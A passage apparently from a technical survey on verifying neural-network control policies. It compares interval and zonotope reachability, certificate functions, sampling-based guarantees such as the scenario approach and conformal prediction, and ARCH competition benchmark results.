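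But every approximation adds an error term to the zonotope, with a new unknown. To keep the computation manageable, tools regularly merge many small terms into a few larger ones, which discards the dependencies among them. The errors then behave like intervals again and can grow from step to step.

### Splitting the initial set

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. Xiang and colleagues prove that the excess width of the interval bound on a network's output is at most the input width times a constant, found by multiplying together the sizes of each layer's weights. For the two-neuron network the constant is 1.8, and the interval bound on the command was 0.72 wide, which is 1.8 times the input width of 0.4. The constant can be very large for a deep network, but halving the input width still halves the limit on the excess.

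In the example with starts between 0.4 and 0.8, plain interval arithmetic can prove arrival if the interval is cut into 31 equal pieces. Each piece is narrow enough that its enclosure enters the goal set within eight steps, before it grows too wide. With 30 pieces, the proof narrowly fails for the piece nearest 0.8. The zonotope needed one piece and six steps.

α,β-CROWN splits only where it has to. It computes a linear lower bound on a quantity that should be positive, such as the depth of the final state inside the goal set, and finds the bound's minimum over the box. If the minimum is positive, that box is finished. If not, the tool splits the box and tries again on the pieces. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

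The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving a box along each of n coordinates produces 2^n pieces, which is 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve state variables and almost 17 million if every piece has to be halved again along every coordinate. A grid of simulated initial states grows in the same way, but a verified box covers every state inside it, so large boxes are enough wherever the bounds are tight.

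Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, show how many boxes a practical case can require. They verified ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance controller for drones. Every second, one of its five neural networks selects one of five turn rates. A run begins when another aircraft comes within 8,000 feet and succeeds if that aircraft leaves this range without coming within 500 feet.

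The other aircraft's starting positions form a circle around the drone, and a single box containing that circle would also contain its centre, where the two aircraft collide. Clavière and colleagues therefore divided the circle into 629 arcs and the other aircraft's possible headings into 316 ranges, which makes 198,764 boxes. They fixed both speeds, so only the position and heading vary. When the proof failed for a box, they split it into eight smaller boxes by halving it in three coordinates, and they repeated this at most once.

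The networks' discrete choices cause further branching, because a box containing states that lead to different turn rates has several successors, up to five per step. To prevent exponential growth, the tool merges nearby boxes that share a turn rate until at most five remain, which makes the bounds looser. After about 12 days of computation, it had proved success for 90.3% of the initial states, but only about 75% of those in which the other aircraft approached from ahead on the left or right.

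### Verified, falsified and unknown

The remaining 9.7% may still be safe. A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the enclosure lies inside the goal set, so every run arrives. "Falsified" means the tool found a valid run that fails. "Unknown" means the tool could establish neither, because the bounds were too loose or time ran out.

An "unknown" verdict is not evidence against the policy. Unsplit intervals give this verdict for the starts between 0.4 and 0.8, even though every run from them arrives. Xie and Alanwar give examples in which the verdict changes from unknown to proven when they replace the Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, without changing the policy or the initial set. A tester who counted unknown boxes as failures would be measuring the verification tool rather than the policy. Undecided boxes are still worth searching for failures, and Clavière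 and colleagues suggest switching to a more robust controller when the system encounters a state in one of them.

The original policy on the circle, −sin θ, can produce all three verdicts. If runs start with |θ| ≤ 3 and the policy updates its command every 0.1 time units, the verdict is unknown. Interval arithmetic bounds sin θ between −1 and 1, so the enclosure grows to |θ| ≤ 3.1 in one step and covers the whole circle after two.

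A better tool can check that the update θ − 0.1·sin θ always increases with θ. The ends of each interval then map to the ends of the next, without any overestimate. If the policy acts continuously, the ends of the enclosure follow the two runs from −3 and 3, which already proved this claim without an enclosure. Both runs are in the goal set by about t = 5.6, so the tool returns "verified". Plain intervals can also prove that these starts arrive before the horizon of 20, but only after the set of starts is split into roughly 1,500 pieces, the narrowest about 0.0007 wide.

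No box that contains θ = π can be verified. The point at π never moves, so every sound enclosure of that box still contains π at every later time and cannot fit inside the goal set. Splitting the box shrinks the undecided region but cannot eliminate it, because one of the pieces must contain π. A tool with exact enclosures that halves the piece next to π 25 times on each side verifies all but 3.0e-8 of the circle for the horizon of 20. The true failure set is 2.6e-8 of the circle.

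For this horizon the tool can also prove failure. Runs that start within 1e-9 of π are still within 0.48 of π at time 20. An exact enclosure of these runs therefore stays outside the goal set the whole time, which proves that none of them reaches the goal in that time.

### What no algorithm can decide

Better bounds and faster computers can't eliminate the "unknown" verdict for every claim. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) consider systems that move in discrete steps and are controlled by a ReLU network. They prove that it is undecidable whether some initial state in a given set ever reaches a target set when the number of steps is unlimited, so no algorithm can give the correct answer for every such system in finite time.

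The theorem holds even when there is only one initial state, the physical system's next state is the network's output, and the network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. One hidden layer is enough if the numbers of inputs and outputs may grow.

The proof builds a network that simulates a two-counter machine, which is a program with two counters and three kinds of instruction: add one to a counter, subtract one from a counter, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a program ever stops. The state of the control system consists of the current line number and the two counters, and each evaluation of the network carries out one instruction.

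To do this, the network must detect which line is current. Let x be the line number minus ℓ, plus 1. For whole numbers,

max(0, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1))

equals 1 if the current line is ℓ and 0 otherwise. It has the same tent shape as the two-neuron policy above. The network contains one small block for each instruction. The block for the current line updates the state, and all the others pass it on unchanged. The final layer adds up the blocks' outputs and subtracts the surplus copies of the old state. If the target set contains the states in which the program has reached its last line, the system reaches the target exactly when the program stops. An algorithm for the reachability problem would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

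With only one initial state, "some start arrives" and "every start arrives" are the same claim, so the theorem also covers the universal claim, but only when there is no deadline. A ReLU network maps a region with flat sides to a finite collection of such regions. If the physical system does the same, a computer can in principle calculate the exact reachable set for any fixed number of steps. The calculation can still take too long, because the number of regions can grow very quickly. Even for a single evaluation of the network, the reachability problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

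Schilling and Zimmermann also show that the problem without a deadline is semi-decidable for some physical systems, including those that switch between finitely many linear modes. An algorithm checks whether any initial state reaches the target after zero steps, then one, then two, and so on. It stops if it finds one and otherwise runs forever, so a search still in progress doesn't show whether the target is reachable. Their proof represents real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and the system as an automaton that reads them, which lets the algorithm check all the initial states at once.

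### Letting runs choose where to split

Simulation can reduce the computation a proof needs without weakening the proof. Xiang and colleagues first evaluate the network at many sample inputs and record the range of outputs. They then bound the output over boxes of inputs. The algorithm splits only the boxes whose bounds extend beyond the sampled range, down to a set minimum width, because splitting the others further cannot improve the overall result.

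They tried this on a network that predicts the position of a robot's hand from two joint angles. Guided by 1,000 evaluations of the network, the algorithm needed 397 boxes to get the same output range as an even grid of 16,384. A poor sample would lead to more splitting but could not make the bound wrong, because every input would still belong to a box with a sound bound. In a second example, they used 100,000 evaluations to help bound the output of a cruise-control network, and used CORA to bound the cars' motion between commands. Together, these bounds proved that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes.

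Before splitting an undecided box, a tool can also simulate the whole closed loop from the box's centre. If the run fails, the tool can report a failure without computing more enclosures. The choice of coordinate also matters, since halving a box along one coordinate produces two pieces instead of the 2^n produced by halving it along all n. The symbolic zonotope method chooses its splits using the unknowns it carries through the loop, which show how much each part of the initial uncertainty contributes to the final width.

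The method of Zhang and colleagues, DeepNNC, replaces enclosures with runs altogether. To find the lowest value that a state variable can have at time t, it simulates from the two ends of an interval of starts. If the results are φ₁ and φ₂, the ends are a distance w apart and the Lipschitz constant is L, no run in between can end below

(φ₁ + φ₂)/2 − L·w/2.

DeepNNC finds the interval with the lowest such bound and starts the next run at the point where that minimum could occur. It stops when the lowest bound is close enough to the lowest value found so far. A search for the highest value works the same way. With several state variables, each evaluation in one coordinate requires a complete search over the others, so the number of runs grows exponentially with dimension.

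The paper calls this procedure sound at every stage, but the proof needs L to be at least the true constant. DeepNNC estimates L by multiplying the steepest slope found in the runs so far by a safety factor. On the circle, such an estimate from a million runs was so far below the true constant that doubling it would not be enough, so the procedure could certify that every run arrives when the run from π does not. The method of Xiang and colleagues avoids this weakness because it uses runs only to decide where to split.

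## Certificate functions, proved for all states or checked on samples

An enclosure has to follow the runs all the way to the goal, and its errors can grow at every step. A certificate function avoids this. It assigns a number V(x) to each state x. If V falls steadily along every run until the run enters the goal set, then every run reaches the goal. The verifier only has to examine a single step or instant of motion from each state, however long the runs are. But someone has to find a suitable V, and the verifier has to check it at every state, so many methods settle for a sample of states.

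### A number that falls until the run arrives

For a deterministic system, V proves arrival if there are a level c and a rate ρ > 0 such that:

1. V is at most c at every initial state.
2. Every state with V ≤ c is safe.
3. V falls at a rate of at least ρ at every state with V ≤ c outside the goal set.

The states with V ≤ c form a sublevel set of V. A run that starts there can't leave before it reaches the goal, because V would have to rise above c. If v is the lowest value of V outside the goal set, the run must reach the goal by time (c − v)/ρ, because V would otherwise fall below v.

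The second condition concerns the states a run passes through on its way to the goal. Suppose the arc from θ = 1.5 to θ = 1.6 is unsafe and the runs start with |θ| ≤ 1.4. With V = 1 − cos θ and c = 0.84, the sublevel set extends only to |θ| = 1.41, so no run enters the unsafe arc.

Control engineers have long used a similar function, the Lyapunov function, to prove that runs converge to a rest point. It is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. A certificate for arrival alone allows V to rise again inside the goal set, so proving that runs also stay there requires another condition. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), a tool that constructs certificates automatically, therefore treats reaching a goal safely and staying there afterwards as separate specifications.

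A valid certificate can be too weak to prove a deadline. Take the policy −sin θ with starts limited to |θ| ≤ 3, from which every run arrives by time 5.7. For V = 1 − cos θ, dV/dt = −sin²θ. Outside the goal set, V falls most slowly at |θ| = 0.1, where the rate is 0.00997. Since V has to fall from 1.990 to 0.005, this certificate proves arrival only by about time 199, which is too late for a horizon of 20. With V = ln tan(|θ|/2), V falls at a rate of exactly 1 everywhere outside the goal set and has to fall from 2.65 to −2.99. This certificate proves arrival by time 5.64, the exact worst-case time, but finding it required solving the system exactly.

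The result for V = 1 − cos θ is poor because it applies the slowest rate to the whole trajectory. V falls at the rate V·(2 − V), which is far higher in the middle of the range than at the ends. The verifier can instead split the range of V into 15 bands, within each of which V or 2 − V changes by at most a factor of two, and use the slowest rate in each band. It can then prove arrival by time 7.7 with the same function.

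For the whole circle, no V can satisfy the third condition, because a point at π never moves and V cannot fall there.

### Training on counterexamples

When nobody can guess V, a computer can search for it in a loop. A learner fits V to a set of training states, a verifier looks for a state that violates the conditions, and the learner adds that state to the training set.

Suppose V on the circle depends only on |θ| and increases linearly on each of three intervals of |θ|, from 0.1 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 3. V falls at a rate equal to its slope times sin|θ|, and the learner has to make this rate at least 1. The total rise of V between |θ| = 0.1 and |θ| = 3 then bounds the arrival time. In each round, the learner picks the smallest slopes that satisfy the condition at the training states.

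| Training states | Slopes | Implied arrival time | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 1.5, 2.75 | 3.38, 1.00, 2.62 | 4.7 | θ = 0.1 |
| 0.1 added | 10.02, 1.00, 2.62 | 7.3 | θ = 3 |
| 3 added | 10.02, 1.00, 7.09 | 9.6 | θ = 0.5 |
| 0.5 added | 10.02, 2.09, 7.09 | 11.7 | none |

The first V satisfies the condition at every training state but falsely implies that all runs arrive by time 4.7. The last V satisfies the condition everywhere and proves that all runs arrive by the deadline of 20.

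In practice, V is usually a neural network, and the loop often trains the policy along with it. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), the verifier is dReal, a solver that decides whether a formula over real numbers has a solution. If dReal finds no violation, the conditions hold everywhere outside a small ball around the target, which the check excludes. Because dReal allows a small numerical error, it can also report violations that aren't real. Kong, Escobar and colleagues note in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) that these false alarms lead to extra rounds of training. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) describes a loop of this kind for a wide range of specifications, including reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

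*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses a mixed-integer optimiser, which handles the on-off choices of ReLU neurons exactly, to find the states that violate the Lyapunov conditions most. It produced stable controllers for a pendulum and for quadrotors in two and three dimensions, but running such a verifier in every training round takes a lot of computation. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) instead finds large batches of counterexamples by following gradients on a graphics processor, and runs a sound verifier once, after training. That final run is necessary because a gradient search can miss violations.

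*PolarNet* (2026) describes a group of methods that use no counterexamples. They repeatedly estimate the region from which the current controller succeeds, then train on states in and around it so that the region grows.

### When the dynamics are random

With random disturbances, V can't be expected to fall on every step, since one gust may raise it. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, require it to fall only on average. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function V with a level M > 1 and a minimum fall ρ > 0 such that:

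1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 at every initial state.
3. V is at least M at every unsafe state.
4. From every state outside the goal set with V ≤ M, the expected value of V after one step is lower by at least ρ.

The policy then reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/M, from every initial state. To see why, stop each run when it enters the goal set or when V reaches M. Let q be the probability that V has reached M within n steps, and s the probability that the run is still going after n steps. The average value of V at the end is at least M·q, and by then V has fallen by at least ρ·n·s on average. These two amounts cannot exceed the starting value, which is at most 1:

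M·q + ρ·n·s ≤ 1.

So q is at most 1/M for every n, and s shrinks to zero as n grows. All other runs have reached the goal. Žikelić and colleagues prove the result for an unlimited horizon, using the same inequality that justifies stopping a sequential test early. The line above also implies that if n is at least M/ρ, then q + s is at most 1/M, so the run has safely reached the goal by step n with probability at least 1 − 1/M.

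As a numerical example, marks 0 to 10 lie along an arc of the circle, with the goal at mark 0 and an unsafe state at mark 10. The point starts at mark 5. On each step it moves one mark towards the goal with probability 2/3, and otherwise a gust pushes it one mark away. The certificate is V = 1.9^(k − 5) at mark k. The expected value after one step is (1/3)·1.9 + (2/3)/1.9 = 0.984 times the current value, so V falls on average. V is 1 at the start and 24.8 at mark 10, so the certificate proves a success probability of just under 96%. The true value is 97.0%. The deadline it proves is much looser. From mark 1, V falls by only 0.0012 on average, so the proof has to allow about 20,000 steps, although a run lasts 14 steps on average.

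*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) tightened the probability bound. If V shrinks on average by a factor γ per step and no run can reach an unsafe state in fewer than N steps, the bound becomes 1 − γ^N/M. In the example, N = 5 and the bound rises to 96.3%. The gain is larger when M is large and each step is small. For γ = 0.99 and the step sizes in one of the paper's test problems, the bound for a certificate with M = 100 rises from 99% to 99.87%.

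The probability in these bounds is taken over the disturbances only. The bounds hold for every initial state, so they do not require a distribution over initial states. A simulated success rate, in contrast, is an average over both initial states and disturbances.

### From a grid to every state

To check the fourth condition at every state, Žikelić and colleagues lay a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. They then require a larger fall at the grid points than the definition does. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. If a state is within τ of a grid point, the policy's actions at the two differ by at most L_π·τ, the next states by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, and the next values of V by at most L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. The current values of V differ by at most L_V·τ. An expected fall of more than τ·K at each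 grid point is therefore enough, with

K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

Suppose the policy on the circle updates its command every 0.1 time units, and let V = |θ|. All three constants are 1, so K = 3. Outside the goal set, V decreases by at least 0.1·sin 0.1, or 0.00998, per update. τ must therefore be below 0.0033, which takes about 870 grid points for |θ| ≤ 3. This K is larger than necessary because multiplying the constants doesn't account for the fact that the current and next values of V largely change together. The decrease, 0.1·sin|θ|, changes by at most 0.1 per unit of angle, so 0.1 can replace 3, and about 30 points are enough.

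For a neural V, the verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound the expected value, splitting the range of the noise into pieces. If a grid point fails the check, it is added to the training set, and the next round uses a finer grid. The training loss also penalises large Lipschitz constants, because small ones permit a coarser grid.

With a limit of three hours per task, Žikelić and colleagues verified success probabilities of 93.3% for a system with two state variables, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for an agent that must avoid two obstacles. A simpler method, which first trained V to prove arrival and only then checked how high V was at the unsafe states, reached 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

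A second experiment started with policies that had received only a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When the loop could also change the policy, it verified 96.7% for the two-variable system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. A failed search for a certificate, like an "unknown" verdict, is not evidence against the policy.

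The 2023 paper shows that long tasks quickly become difficult to verify, even with two state variables. An agent had to cross a square arena of nine rooms under random disturbances. The method couldn't verify a policy trained on the whole task, and that policy occasionally hit a wall in simulation. The method succeeded after splitting the route into three stages, each with its own policy and certificate. Moving from the starting room to one of its neighbours had a verified success probability of 75.1%. Because the stages' probabilities multiply, three stages at that level would guarantee only a 42% chance of completing the route.

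Kong and colleagues build the check into the training. They divide the state space into cells, calculate bounds on V and its expected rate of change over each cell, and minimise the sum of the worst possible violations. When that sum reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state, so no separate verification is necessary. The algorithm splits only the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that easily satisfy the conditions. It trained a policy and a certificate for moving NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft from near-hover to forward flight, in a simplified model with three state variables. The proof that the manoeuvre succeeds with probability at least 95% used 167,411 cells and took 23 hours.

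### Conditions checked on random states

For systems with more variables, Kong and colleagues drop the cells and check the conditions at randomly drawn states. They use the scenario approach, a general method for optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints. It solves the problem with N randomly sampled constraints in place of all of them, then bounds the probability that the solution violates another constraint drawn from the same distribution. If the problem is convex and has w adjustable numbers, that probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β provided that

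N ≥ 2·(ln(1/β) + w)/ε.

This bound depends on the number of adjustable weights, because the solution is fitted to the same samples that are used to check it. Like the zero-failure bound, it does not depend on the number of state variables.

A neural network's output is not a convex function of all its weights. Kong and colleagues therefore train the network first and then adjust only the weights of its last layer, on which V depends linearly. Finding the weights with the highest M is then a linear program, which a computer can solve with a million sampled states. The adjustment was necessary in every verification case, because the trained network violated a condition at some sampled state.

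The table compares their two methods. All the systems except the pendulum are versions of geometric Brownian motion, a random process whose noise grows with the state. The cell method proved a success probability of 95%. The scenario method used a million samples and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| System | Cells | Time | Share of states possibly in violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 9,227 | 7 minutes | 5.6e-5 | 30 seconds |
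| Brownian, 2 variables | 607 | 14 seconds | 1.3e-4 | 92 seconds |
| Brownian, 3 variables | 7,319 | 11 minutes | 1.3e-4 | 93 seconds |
| Brownian, 4 variables | 61,228 | 71 minutes | 5.6e-5 | 31 seconds |
| Brownian, 5 variables | 342,208 | 32 hours | 5.6e-5 | 31 seconds |
| Brownian, 10 variables | not run | – | 1.3e-4 | 94 seconds |

For ten variables, the scenario method gives a success probability of 99.9994%, compared with 95% from the cells. Kong and colleagues state that the higher figure holds if V also satisfies the conditions in the small set of states that the samples may have missed, but the method cannot establish that it does.

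### How a tiny exception can stop most runs

If V violates the conditions on a share ε of the states, more than a share ε of the runs may fail to reach the goal, because a run passes through many states and a single state where the conditions fail can stop it.

Suppose the policy on the circle acts continuously and equals −sin θ, except within 1e-6 of θ = 1 and θ = −1, where it drops to zero. Runs start uniformly from |θ| ≤ 3. Outside the goal set, the function V = 1 − cos θ decreases at all but a fraction 6.7e-7 of the states. If a tester checks a million random states, all of them pass with 51% probability. The tester then correctly concludes, with 95% confidence, that the conditions fail on at most a fraction 3e-6 of the states. Yet two thirds of all runs, those that start with |θ| above 1, get stuck before reaching the goal.

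Checking states one at a time does not show where runs go. Simulating whole runs would reveal this problem almost immediately, because ten random runs would all succeed in only about one of every 59,000 such tests.

A tester can turn a bound on states into a bound on runs by also proving that runs do not concentrate too much in any region. Suppose a sampled state is violating with probability at most ε, every run takes at most n steps, and at each step a state is at most C times as likely to occur as under the sampling distribution. Then the probability that a run visits a violating state is at most n·C·ε. For the unmodified policy, checked every 0.1 time units, n is 57 and C is about 10, so an ε of 3e-6 limits the share of failing runs to about 0.17%. In the example with the two bad spots, no finite C exists because runs concentrate without limit.

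Even without such traps, C tends to be enormous for good policies when the state has many dimensions, because these policies bring runs together. If the distances between runs shrink tenfold in each of twelve state variables, the density of runs rises by a factor of 10^12.

The same gap affects training loops that stop before removing every violation. The first stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends when the measured violation rate is below 1% and the stored set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 rounds. The resulting V may be a good starting point for further training, but having violations on only 1% of states is not by itself evidence that 99% of runs reach the goal.

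### Whole runs as samples

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, avoid this gap by making each sample a complete run. They test reachable tubes. For a goal set, the tube contains all initial states from which the system can enter the set within the horizon. For an unsafe set, it contains the states from which the system will enter the set whatever it does, so the states outside the tube are safe. The classical method computes the tube on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. Lin and Bansal use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to predict how close the best possible run from each state comes to the set. The network supplies both a policy and an estimated tube, either of which may be wrong.

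To test the estimate, Lin and Bansal draw N states from the region that the network classifies as safe, simulate the policy from each one, and count the failures, k. Binomial tail inversion then bounds the failure probability within the region. They derive this bound from a version of the scenario approach that allows some sampled constraints to fail.

They then derive it again from split conformal prediction, a machine learning method for attaching error rates to predictions. It scores each run, here by how badly it went. A new run and the N tested ones are drawn in the same way, so the new run is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 scores. The probability that it is one of the k + 1 worst is therefore (k + 1)/(N + 1). If the new run is not among them, at least one successful test run did no better, so the new run succeeded too. This bounds the failure probability on average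 over all possible test samples. For a bound with a stated confidence, conformal prediction gives exactly the binomial formula, and Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem in general. A tester therefore gains nothing in this setting by choosing conformal prediction over the scenario method, or the reverse.

One of their test systems has three cars that must not collide and nine state variables in total. They ran 3,684,118 simulations, the number of failure-free runs needed to bound the failure probability at 1e-5 with β = 1e-16. In one region, 731 runs failed, but the binomial formula still bounds the failure probability there at about 2.7e-4 with the same confidence. An earlier method by Lin and Bansal could only certify regions without a single failure. Accepting a guarantee of 99.974% instead of 99.999% increased the certified region from 56% to 81%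 of the state region.

They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes, so that its predictions matched what its own policy achieved. The table gives the certified share of the state region for a failure probability of at most 1e-4.

| System | State variables | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
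| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

The zero in the last row means that the original network could not identify a region where failures were rare enough, not that the rocket always crashes.

Correcting for the choice among many candidate regions hardly matters when β = 1e-16, because the total error probability is still only 1e-10 with a million candidates.

### Fresh samples or the same ones again

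A tester who has fitted a certificate or a region to some samples can either account for the fitting or draw new samples. Dietrich and colleagues compared the two approaches on estimates of reachable sets, using 3,000 simulated runs and β = 1e-9. The holdout method divides these runs between fitting and testing. Wait-and-judge fits the set to all 3,000 runs, then counts the runs whose removal would change the set. A higher count gives a weaker bound. Counting these runs requires removing each run in turn and refitting the set.

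| System | Method | Bound on the probability of ending outside | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator, 2 variables | Holdout | 0.018 | 10 to 15 seconds |
| Duffing oscillator, 2 variables | Wait-and-judge | 0.035 | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | Holdout | 0.019 | 35 to 50 seconds |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | Wait-and-judge | 0.051 | 5.5 hours |

For each system, the two methods produced sets of nearly the same size, so the holdout method did not get its lower bound from a larger set. The holdout method does need a sensible division of the runs between fitting and holdout. With only ten runs for fitting, the set for the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of chaotic motion, was far too small and the bound was 0.776. The figures in the table come from the best divisions tried, which used 1,500 runs to fit the oscillator's set and 1,000 to fit the quadrotor's.

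Fresh samples would also tighten the bound for the certificates of Kong and colleagues. If V passed at a million new states, the zero-failure formula would bound the share of violating states at 2.1e-5 with the same confidence, about a sixth of the 1.3e-4 they report for ten variables. This still wouldn't bound the share of runs that fail.

For a simple linear system, Dietrich and colleagues also estimated a tube that had to contain each run at every time step. Of 1,500 fresh runs, 138 left the tube, which gives a bound of 0.144. Requiring a run to stay in the tube throughout is much stricter than checking only where it ends.

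This distinction matters in *From Global to Local* (2026), where Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues use sampled guarantees to decide during a flight whether to trust a learned policy. In their simulated race, a drone must safely overtake an opponent on the way to a gate, and the joint state has twelve variables. Before the race, they simulate 158 pairs of runs from neighbouring starts, with the second run in each pair replaying the commands of the first, and record the largest distance between paired runs at each time step. During the race, they simulate one run from each point of a grid and certify the point if the run would still succeed after drifting by the recorded distances.

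Smith and colleagues state that this certificate wrongly approves a start with probability at most 10%, at 99.9% confidence. For the distance at a single time step, 158 samples support a lower figure, 4.3%. But approval depends on the recorded distances at every step up to arrival, and their proof bounds the probability for each step separately. Their simulations last 30 steps, and if the 30 distances count as 30 adjustable numbers in the scenario formula, 158 samples limit the probability of wrong approval only to 47%. A further weakness is that the commands are replayed, so the result shows that they work from a neighbouring start, not that the policy would choose them there.

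When the drone is outside the certified region, the method draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge and simulates 158 runs from random states in it. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and repeats the test with new samples. If none fail, it accepts the policy inside the ball, with a stated failure probability of at most 10%. These samples are whole runs of the policy itself, so the objections to the first certificate don't apply. However, repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass, and Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the complete procedure to future work. Outside both the certified region and the ball, a slower planner steers the drone back towards the nearest certified state.

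In tests from 500 initial states, this combination won the race safely more often than the learned policy or the planner alone. Its calculations averaged 126 milliseconds per step, but the drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds. Smith and colleagues stress that their bounds apply to states drawn from the sampling distributions, not to the states the drone meets in flight.

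## What simulation and formal tools conclude on the same problems

Published results for different methods are hard to compare because each paper uses its own policies, initial sets and computers. The ARCH competition, the source of the unicycle problem described earlier, removes these differences. Sasaki and colleagues report that the 2026 competition ran four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks, all on the same 64-core server. Each benchmark consists of a system's equations of motion, a trained network, an initial set and a claim to check. Some benchmarks have several versions, making 23 problems in all.

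The formal tools use simulated runs to refute claims and set propagation to prove them, often after splitting the initial set into boxes. CORA and CROWN-Reach search for failing runs by sampling initial states.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach together prove 14 of the 23 claims, refute seven and leave two undecided. immrax attempted only six problems, and it assumes that the policy updates its command continuously, which can change the verdict. Eight of the 23 problems concern one collision avoidance system for aircraft. Its specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools analyzed only accelerations chosen by fixed rules. The five refutations are valid because one choice that violates the specification is enough to refute a claim, but the three proofs cover only the fixed rules.

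The table shows the results for the problems discussed below.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown |
| Navigation, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
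| Airplane | refuted, 6.8 s | refuted, 6.1 s | refuted, 1.9 s |
| Double pendulum, tight limits | refuted, 5.6 s | refuted, 1.2 s | refuted, 0.4 s |
| Double pendulum, wide limits | unknown, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |

The competition does not measure failure rates. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a statistical method took part in 2024, but none has since. Simulation could have added a bound on the failure rate. If a million independent, uniformly drawn starts on any of these problems all succeeded, the zero-failure bound would limit the failure probability to 3.0e-6 with 95% confidence. A box-shaped failure set with the same proportions as the initial set could then be up to 0.17% as wide as the initial set if two variables differ between starts, 4.2% if four do and 12% if six do.

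### Quadrotor: three tools and one policy

In the quadrotor benchmark, a drone must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, with a horizon of 5 seconds. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4. The policy has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and issues a new command every 0.1 seconds.

CORA proves the claim for the whole initial set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach also proves it, but has to divide the set into 1,024 boxes and takes almost an hour. JuliaReach is not precise enough to prove it for the whole set, although simulations suggest that the policy is correct. It succeeds only when all six variables start between −0.004 and 0.004. This box is a hundredth as wide as the initial set in each dimension, so it makes up 1e-12 of the volume. Covering the whole set with such boxes, at about 10 seconds each, would take roughly 300,000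 years.

A million successful runs would be weaker evidence than CORA's proof, because they could miss a failure set about 0.1 wide in all six directions. But they would be far stronger evidence than JuliaReach's partial proof, which would still hold if the policy failed from almost every state in the initial set. Even ten successful runs would be better evidence about the full set than that partial proof, because they bound the failure probability at 26%.

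The proof can also be faster than simulation. At 1,000 runs per second, a simulator completes about 33,000 runs in the 33 seconds CORA needs, which is enough to bound the failure probability at 9e-5. However, CORA's developers tuned its settings for each benchmark, and the 33 seconds do not include that work.

The drone's angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero, so neither the proof nor simulations from this initial set cover a drone that starts slightly tilted.

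For a policy that balances a pole on a cart, CORA also needs a smaller initial set to prove that the pole settles. The range of each of four variables has to shrink to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. CROWN-Reach returns "unknown" for the full set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control updates cause the difficulty. The policy issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, so the enclosure has to stay tight through 500 updates in the ten-second horizon, compared with 50 for the quadrotor.

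### Docking: correct-looking runs without a proof

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. The limit is 0.2 + 0.002054·d, where d is the distance between them. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocity components start between −0.28 and 0.28. The claim is that the spacecraft obeys the limit for 40 seconds, not that it arrives. Within the limit, it can cover less than a fifth of the distance in that time.

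Simulated runs look correct, but no tool proves the claim for the full initial set. CORA's enclosure of the reachable states grows too large to prove the claim. JuliaReach finds a proof when the range of each velocity component is halved, which reduces the initial set to a quarter of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only specification of its kind in the competition.

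The small safety margin may be another reason. At the nearest starting position, the highest possible starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure that overestimates this speed by 2% violates the limit. Halving the velocities increases the smallest margin at the start from 0.007 to 0.205, which may be why JuliaReach then succeeds.

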